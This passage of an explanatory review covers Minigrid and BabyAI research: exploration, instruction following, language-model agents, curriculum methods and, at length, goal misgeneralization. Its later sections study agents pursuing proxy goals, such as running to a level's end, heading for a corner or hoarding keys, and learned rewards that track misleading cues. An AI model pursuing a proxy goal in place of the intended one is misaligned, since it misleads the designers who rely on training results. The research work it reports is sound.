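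DREAM was the only method that learned to read the sign and solve the task. Three methods that trained exploration and reward-seeking together (E-RL², VariBAD and IMPORT) stayed away from the objects and earned close to 0. IMPORT also had the identification numbers during training, so access to them does not explain DREAM's success. Liu and colleagues also calculated the best possible result for PEARL, which explores by guessing which version of the task it is in and acting as if the guess were right. Even at its best, PEARL could not explore optimally, because an agent that assumes the object is blue has no reason to check the sign.

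Because there are only three possible words, the agent could recognize each one as a picture without reading it. The task therefore tests whether the agent looks for information and uses it more than whether it can read.

### BabyAI: instructions of graded difficulty

In BabyAI, the agent receives an instruction with its observation and has to learn what the instruction means. Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) built Minigrid for BabyAI because they found existing grid worlds unsuitable for a language whose phrases combine freely.

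The language is a small subset of English with a formal grammar. Each clause is a command to go to an object, pick it up, open a door, or put one object next to another. A description can include a colour and a location, as in "the red ball on your left". "And" joins two clauses that the agent may complete in either order, while "then" and "after you" fix the order. An instruction can contain only one "then" or "after you", but the grammar still produces 2.48 × 10^19 instructions. A program checks whether the agent has carried out an instruction, and it accepts any red door for "go to a red door". Instructions can leave out necessary steps. For example, "open the green door" may require finding a green key first.

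The researchers divided the skills into 13 competencies, such as navigating a maze, understanding "put" instructions and moving objects out of the way. They combined these into 19 BabyAI levels, each a family of tasks. The easiest, GoToObj, has a single object in one room, so the agent can succeed without understanding the instruction. GoToLocal adds other objects, so the agent needs the instruction. GoTo spreads the objects over a maze of nine rooms. The last level, BossLevel, requires all 13 competencies.

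BabyAI has a scripted expert, called the bot, that stands in for a human teacher and can demonstrate every level. The bot receives the instruction already divided into its grammatical parts and keeps a stack of subgoals. If a locked door blocks its way to a ball, it puts "find the key" on top of the stack, completes that subgoal, and resumes heading for the ball. It knows only the cells it has already seen, so its demonstrations include the searching a learner would also have to do.

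BabyAI mainly measures sample efficiency, the smallest number of demonstrations or training episodes an agent needs to reach 99% success. The table gives the original results, in thousands, for agents that imitated the bot and agents that learned with PPO. The ranges are 99% intervals.

| BabyAI level | Demonstrations | PPO episodes |
|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBallGrey | 8.4–12.4 | 15.9–17.4 |
| GoToRedBall | 50–62 | 261–334 |
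| GoToLocal | 149–193 | 903–1,114 |
| PickupLoc | 204–241 | 1,447–1,643 |
| PutNextLocal | 245–323 | 2,186–2,727 |
| GoTo | 341–409 | 816–1,964 |

In GoToLocal, the bot needs about five steps to reach an object in the same room. At ten seconds each, a person would need more than 400 hours to give 150,000 demonstrations. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues concluded that teaching by real people would require at least a thousandfold improvement.

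When the bot gave new demonstrations only for missions the agent had failed, the agent needed fewer than 2,000 demonstrations to learn GoToRedBallGrey, instead of at least 8,000. Practice on an easier level could also help, depending on the level. Agents that first learned GoToLocal needed 183,000 to 216,000 demonstrations for GoTo, about half the usual number. Agents that first learned GoToObjMaze needed 444,000 to 602,000, more than agents with no practice. The researchers found this counter-intuitive. One possible reason is that the agents had learned to ignore the instruction, since GoToObjMaze has the same maze as GoTo but only one object.

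### What BabyAI 1.1 improved

Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2020) changed the agent in *BabyAI 1.1* but kept the same tasks. They removed pooling, which discards detail about where things are in the image, and added shortcuts that carry information past some of the network's layers. They also gave each code for an object, colour or door state its own learned list of numbers, so the network no longer treated the codes as quantities.

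The changes to the network reduced the PPO episodes needed for GoToLocal from 1.31 million to 437,000, while GoToRedBallGrey still needed 21,000. Most of the gain in GoToLocal came from removing pooling. The shortcuts halved the episodes needed for PutNextLocal but raised those for GoTo from 454,000 to 813,000. The new treatment of the codes helped most when demonstrations were few. With 10,000 demonstrations, it raised success in GoTo from 76.3% to 96.1%.

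With a million demonstrations per level, success on BossLevel rose from 77% to 90.4%. Success on GoToImpUnlock fell from 87.2% to 84.0%, but each figure comes from one training run and 512 test episodes, so a difference that small could be due to chance.

These results also help separate failures of language from failures of navigation. GoToImpUnlock uses the same kind of "go to" instruction as GoTo, where the new agent succeeded every time, but adds a locked door that the instruction doesn't mention. The agent's success rate was 16 points lower there, probably because of the extra searching and planning. GoToSeq keeps the ordinary maze but joins several "go to" instructions together, and the agent succeeded 96.7% of the time. Some of that small loss may come from the longer walks that longer instructions require.

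### Language models as agents

A large language model can already interpret an instruction like "go to the red ball", so how many demonstrations it needs to learn the words is no longer the main question. It still has to turn a description or picture of the grid into a series of actions and keep track of what it has done.

*BALROG* (2024) tests this in six games, including BabyAI and the dungeon game NetHack, without giving the models examples or training in the games. The models of 2024 did fairly well on the easier games and very poorly on NetHack, and they did worse when they received images as well as text. Those scores are now a historical baseline. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which uses BALROG for practical exercises, puts BabyAI first in its ordering of the games from easy to hard.

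*AgentSpec* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, June 2026) tested language models on ten Minigrid tasks, with one fixed layout per task and a limit of 100 steps. The models, GPT-5 mini and four Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, received images and a text prompt. The researchers combined each model with different scaffolds, meaning added procedures for reasoning, memory and checking its own decisions.

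No combination of model and scaffold solved more than six of the ten tasks. GPT-5 mini solved three without added reasoning and six when several copies debated each action. Two of those six successes came at steps 97 and 100, so a slightly lower step limit would have reduced the score to four. The Qwen model with 2 billion parameters also solved six with debate, one more than the 27-billion model with the same scaffold. With only ten layouts, one task changes the score by ten percentage points, so the ranking of scaffolds is unreliable. The results are also weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. Chen and colleagues ran the larger GPT-5 on a delivery game but not on Minigrid.

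GPT-5 mini ran with 18 scaffolds, and none of them solved FourRooms, LavaCrossing or the harder of two SimpleCrossing tasks. The instruction in all three is always to reach the green square, so trouble with varied wording cannot explain the failures. In GoToObject, where the instruction names the target, 14 of the 18 scaffolds succeeded. Fetch and GoToDoor also name a target, but only three scaffolds succeeded in Fetch and one in GoToDoor. Each task was tested on a single layout, which is not enough to show why these two were harder.

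Chen and colleagues also sorted the Minigrid failures by cause, attributing 33% to unfamiliarity with the environment's rules, 29% to misunderstanding what had already happened, 13% to missing history, 13% to poor strategy and 11% to badly formed output. They had no separate category for misunderstanding the instruction, so the breakdown doesn't show how common that was. In one example, the mission was to fetch a purple key, and a purple ball lay directly ahead. The model decided to pick up the ball to clear its path, which did not serve the mission, although it had not confused the two objects. In another, it correctly turned toward the goal but did not allow for the lava in between.

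## Generalization to new layouts and to the intended goal

An agent that always reached the goal in its training mazes can fail in a new maze by getting lost or by easily finding its way to the wrong place. Success rate doesn't distinguish these failures, but they need different remedies. An agent that gets lost needs practice in more varied mazes, while one that goes to the wrong place needs training mazes in which going there earns no reward.

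### Choosing the training layouts

The simplest way to prepare an agent for unseen layouts is domain randomization, which means training on random layouts from a fixed distribution. Most Minigrid tasks work this way by default. But a fairly skilled agent can already solve most random layouts, so it learns little from much of its training.

An alternative is to train where the agent has the most room to improve. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define a policy's regret in a layout as

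regret = best possible return in the layout − the policy's return.

If the best possible return is 0.9 and the agent averages 0.2, its regret is 0.7. If a wall seals off the goal, the best possible return and the regret are both 0. Regret is therefore a better guide than low reward, because a program that selected mazes only for low reward would keep choosing the sealed maze, where no agent could learn anything.

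The best possible return is usually unknown, so each method has to estimate regret. PAIRED, an early method, trains a second agent alongside the first and uses the difference between their returns as the estimate. A third program builds the layouts and receives more reward when this difference is larger. Prioritized level replay (PLR) instead samples random layouts, stores those with the highest estimated regret, and trains the agent on them repeatedly. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random changes to the stored layouts, such as adding a wall, and keeps the changed versions that have high regret. Hard mazes can therefore develop gradually from easy ones.

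### What 1,000 random mazes can still distinguish

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, compared these approaches on 15×15 Minigrid mazes with up to 60 blocks. They also introduced PATH, which starts with an empty room, adds one to five blocks at a time, and moves on to a harder layout only after the agent has done well enough in the current one. All the agents learned with PPO and saw a 5×5 window of the maze. The table gives success rates after 20,000 policy updates, averaged over five training runs, for 1,000 random mazes and three of the ten hand-built ones.

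| Method | Random mazes | Sixteen rooms, fewer doors | Labyrinth | Maze 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 95.0% | 42% | 60% | 23% |
| PLR | 97.7% | 61% | 100% | 59% |
| ACCEL | 97.6% | 28% | 58% | 100% |
| PATH | 99.4% | 87% | 100% | 100% |

On the random mazes, the best method failed on about 6 in 1,000 and the worst on about 50. The test can therefore rank methods by how often they fail, even though their success rates are close. It gives little information about how directly agents reach the goal, because Liu and Chen counted a maze as solved if the agent got any reward within 250 steps. An agent that wandered for 240 steps scored the same as one that walked straight to the goal. The test mazes also came from the same pool as the training mazes, and scattering blocks at random rarely produces the long corridors of a labyrinth.

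The hand-built mazes separate the methods much more clearly, but each method had only five runs. Domain randomization's 60% success rate in Labyrinth has a standard error of 24 points. Three runs that always succeeded and two that always failed would give both figures. Results on single mazes may therefore depend heavily on which runs went well. The average over all ten mazes is more reliable. PATH averaged about 98%, while PLR and ACCEL averaged about 80%.

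PATH's advantage in Minigrid came from adding blocks gradually and waiting for the agent to master each step. Its second stage uses regret, but Liu and Chen report that the Minigrid experiment never reached that stage, so PATH's success there is not evidence for regret-based training. Each run took about 50 hours of GPU time, compared with about 100 for PLR and ACCEL.

A high success rate in unseen layouts doesn't require reinforcement learning. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave the coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, the source code of several benchmarks, including Minigrid. Codex wrote policies as ordinary programs and revised them after trial runs. Across the benchmarks, these programs matched or outperformed conventional reinforcement learning on random seeds that Codex had not seen, and they needed far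 less experience. A program that searches systematically for the goal square will find it in almost any Minigrid maze.

Scores on the random mazes also cannot show whether an agent has learned the intended goal. Each maze contains one green goal square and no other green object, so an agent that seeks anything green would score the same as one that seeks the goal.

### What counts as goal misgeneralization

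Goal misgeneralization means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, chose examples that met three conditions:

- The agent behaves well in training and badly in the new situation, without further training there.
- It visibly keeps its skills in the new situation.
- Observers can attribute a goal to it, meaning that there is some non-trivial task at which it now does almost as well as possible.

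The definition concerns behaviour, so it doesn't require the agent to represent a goal internally. It also assumes that the feedback in training was correct. If the designer rewarded the wrong thing and the agent learned to pursue it, the mistake is in the reward rather than in how the agent generalized.

One example from Shah and colleagues takes place in a grid-world unrelated to Minigrid. The agent earns reward for collecting apples, loses reward when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields for protection. They trained one agent in 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always around, and then tested it for 200 steps. After the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields and so collected fewer apples. An agent trained in 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters, and it switched to apples.

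Another of their agents, in a 3D world, got stuck in one place when the researchers flipped its view upside down. It failed to generalize, but this did not meet the definition of goal misgeneralization because the agent no longer did anything competently.

The best-known demonstrations of goal misgeneralization used games from Procgen, a collection of procedurally generated arcade games, rather than Minigrid. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) modified several of these games. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training layouts greatly reduced the problem.

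In one maze game, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. The training reward had never distinguished colour from shape, so neither choice was wrong by that standard. Minigrid's coloured keys, balls and boxes make it easy to create the same ambiguity, and researchers have built related tests in the library.

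### Confusing Minigrid

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024), Chen, Toyer and Shkurti made six Minigrid tasks with misleading cues. A neural network learned a reward function from comparisons between recorded episodes, and PPO then trained the agents on this learned reward instead of the environment's own.

In three of the tasks (Empty, Dynamic Obstacles and Lava), the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and becomes calm when it stops. In successful recordings the agent stops at the goal, so the network may learn to reward calm water rather than reaching the goal. In the other three tasks, 90% of training cases contain a misleading cue. The goal is usually in one particular place in Lava-Position, the target door is usually in the upper wall in Go to Door, and the key is usually yellow in Fetch. These regularities disappear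 in testing.

The proposed remedy, IMPEC, chooses the recordings whose ranking would reduce the network's uncertainty most and sorts them from best to worst. A strict ranking of 30 recordings implies 435 pairwise comparisons, many of which nobody has to make separately, because if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The table shows mean returns over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets. The p-value is the probability of an advantage at least this large if IMPEC were no better than the standard method.

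| Task | Shift in testing | Standard method | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | No | 12.90 (8.20) | 18.13 (2.15) | 0.10 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | No | 7.17 (6.56) | 11.78 (2.82) | 0.09 |
| Lava | No | 8.70 (12.83) | 17.65 (1.97) | 0.08 |
| Lava-Position | Yes | 3.51 (1.26) | 7.21 (2.20) | 0.01 |
| Fetch | Yes | 10.60 (2.85) | 11.52 (1.17) | 0.26 |
| Go to Door | Yes | 1.58 (0.31) | 1.67 (0.53) | 0.37 |

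IMPEC's average was higher in every task, but only the Lava-Position result was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. One significant result among six tasks is weaker evidence than it would be if only that task had been tested. Every method did badly in Go to Door, including two others that actively choose comparisons. The standard method's results varied widely in Lava, which fits the researchers' explanation that some runs learned the intended reward while others learned the misleading one.

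Chen and colleagues also found that the standard method's results became as consistent as IMPEC's only with 1,500 comparisons. They describe this as ten times IMPEC's data, but that counts only the 150 comparisons that IMPEC started with. IMPEC used another 150 for sorting, so the standard method needed about five times as much data.

These tasks only partly fit the conditions for goal misgeneralization. The agents performed poorly, but low returns alone do not show whether they kept their skills or which goal they pursued. In Go to Door, one could count how often the agent walks to the upper door when the target is elsewhere. Nearly always doing so would be strong evidence of a wrong goal, whereas a low score from wandering or stopping halfway would reflect a lack of skill. The water tasks fit less well, because standing still keeps the water calm and takes no skill.

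The source of the error also differs from that in CoinRun, where the agent learned to run to the end of the level even though the reward was correct. In Confusing Minigrid, the learned reward itself can be wrong, so an agent that stands still may be maximizing the reward it received. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about how reward models go wrong than about how agents learn the wrong goal from a correct reward.

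### A policy that people can read

In Minigrid's DistShift task, the agent has to get past lava to a goal in the top right corner. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on this task with SYMPOL, which uses PPO to learn a decision tree instead of a neural network. Each branch checks whether a certain object is in a certain cell of the agent's view, so a person can follow the whole policy from observation to action.

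The agent solved the task consistently, but its policy, a readable tree, showed that it had not learned to look for the goal. It followed the wall by keeping an empty cell on its left, and it avoided stepping into lava. This was enough to reach the goal in the corner of the training layout, but the agent got stuck when the researchers moved the goal and the lava. Policies that were not readable trees failed in the same way, but the cause was harder to see. After the researchers retrained the agent with domain randomization, it learned a new tree for identifying the goal and walking to it, and it solved the changed layouts.

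Marton and colleagues present this as goal misgeneralization, but getting stuck suggests that the agent never had the skill the changed layouts required. The tree had rules for not entering lava but none for going around it, so the agent could not have reached many of the new goals even if it had been seeking them. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to produce robust skills, because otherwise agents tend to memorize simple sequences of actions. A single fixed layout doesn't provide that variety.

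The case that the agent learned a wrong goal would be stronger if it followed the wall competently around a new room and passed a goal in plain view. Removing the lava and putting the goal in the middle of the room would test this. Whether or not the agent learned a wrong goal, the readable policy was useful because it showed what to change in the test layouts before anyone had run them.

### Why rare layouts matter

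Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied goal misgeneralization with a mouse that has to find cheese in a maze. In most training layouts the cheese is in the top left corner, so going to that corner is a proxy goal, one that requires nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal during training. The two goals require different behaviour only in layouts where the cheese is somewhere else.

Suppose that 1% of the training layouts place the cheese outside the corner, that finding the cheese is worth 1, and that there is no discounting. A mouse that always goes to the corner earns 0.99 on average, and the best possible average is 1. Training rarely finds a perfect policy, and if it stops within 0.02 of the best average, it could stop at this one. If the cheese is never in the corner after training, the same policy earns 0.

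The first theorem in the paper by Abdel Sadek and colleagues generalizes this example. If the share of separating layouts is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates, there is a policy that counts as good enough in training but later pursues the proxy goal at the expense of the intended one. The theorem proves only that such a policy exists. Whether an agent learns it depends on the network, the algorithm and chance.

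Regret-based training uses an adversary, here a program that searches for the layouts with the highest regret. It would train the mouse only on the layouts where the mouse fails, so the mouse's average regret would be 1 instead of 0.01, far above the tolerated 0.02. According to the second theorem, if a policy's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the minimum, its return after training is also within that margin of the best return on any mix of layouts.

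The proof uses the theorem's assumption that the agent sees the whole layout, which means some policy acts optimally in every layout and has zero regret. A policy within 0.02 of this zero minimum has a regret of at most 0.02 on any mix of layouts, including the mix it encounters later.

The guarantee assumes that the adversary can find or create the separating layouts and that the reward is correct in them. It also weakens under partial observability, which is normal in Minigrid. An agent that cannot see which of two rooms contains the goal will sometimes search the wrong one first, so even the best policy has some regret, and the guarantee must allow for it.

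### How regret-based training worked in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these predictions in three grid-worlds that they wrote in JAX, which are neither Minigrid tasks nor reimplementations of them. In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse faces the task described above. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and a dish usually share a cell, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In Keys and Chests, the mouse collects keys but earns reward only for opening chests. Most training layouts have 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key is useful. The test layouts have 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting all the keys wastes time.

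The researchers varied the share of training layouts that separate the intended goal from the wrong one, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. With domain randomization, agents learned the wrong goal in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests until this share reached about 10%. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every environment. Training for much longer helped only slightly in Cheese on a Dish, the one task where the researchers report trying it.

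These experiments fit Shah and colleagues' conditions better than the Minigrid cases do, because the researchers also measured the return for the proxy goal. When agents trained with domain randomization failed to get the intended reward in the test layouts, they still earned a high proxy return. They had kept their skills but were using them to pursue the proxy goal.

PLR and ACCEL usually did better because they selected the rare separating layouts far more often than chance. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method learned the intended goal when only 1% of layouts separated the two goals. The strongest combination was ACCEL with exact regret, which a graph algorithm calculated by solving each maze. This combination was robust in all three tasks, even when only 1 in 100,000 layouts separated the goals.

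PLR can replay only layouts it has already drawn, so it cannot help if no separating layout ever appears. ACCEL also modifies layouts, so it can help, but only if its changes can create a separating layout, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. The main experiments did not allow such changes. In a further test that did, ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralization even when the original distribution contained no separating layouts.

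Exact regret can rarely be computed outside such small worlds. As a practical alternative, the study estimated regret as the agent's best return so far in a layout minus its current average there. This estimate was badly biased in Keys and Chests. Chests are scarce in the separating layouts, so the agent seldom gets a high return there by luck, and the estimate stays low. Suppose the best possible return in a layout is 3, the agent averages 1, and its best attempt so far earned 1.2. The true regret is 2, but the estimate is 0.2, so the adversary passes over a layout that the agent needs to train on.

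With this estimate, ACCEL did worse in Keys and Chests than plain domain randomization. Altering layouts seems to have hurt its performance by producing more layouts with high scores under the faulty estimate. The theorem therefore supports minimizing true regret, but a practical method's benefit depends on how well it estimates regret in the rare layouts that matter most.

### Telling the agent what the goal is

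Another possible remedy is to state the goal explicitly. A reward for reaching the key in the corner fits both "go to the key" and "go to the corner", but the instruction "go to the key" specifies only the first. Giulio Starace explored this idea in a 2023 master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the approach as using natural-language task descriptions to make an agent more likely to learn the intended goal. The thesis's code, listed on the Ecosyste.ms page *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces*, includes a modified version of BabyAI and a video of the mission "go to the key".

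Whether following that mission is evidence against goal misgeneralization depends on what the agent saw in training. If the key was always in the corner and the mission never changed, the agent could ignore the words and still get every reward. BabyAI's GoToObj level has a similar weakness because it contains only one object.

The instruction becomes useful when the same room contains a key and a ball and the mission can name either one. An agent that always goes to the corner will then fail whenever the mission names the object that isn't in the corner. Varied missions can therefore expose this behavior, as can layouts that separate the goal from the corner. The missions may be easier to produce, since the designer can change the words without rebuilding the room.

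Some ambiguity can remain even then. If every key in training is yellow and no other object is, the agent may learn that "key" means "yellow thing", as the maze agent of Langosco and colleagues followed colour instead of shape. A pretrained language model may already represent the difference between a key and a colour, but the agent still has to learn which objects in the grid the word refers to. To learn this, it needs training with keys of several colours, or at least with a yellow ball that earns no reward.
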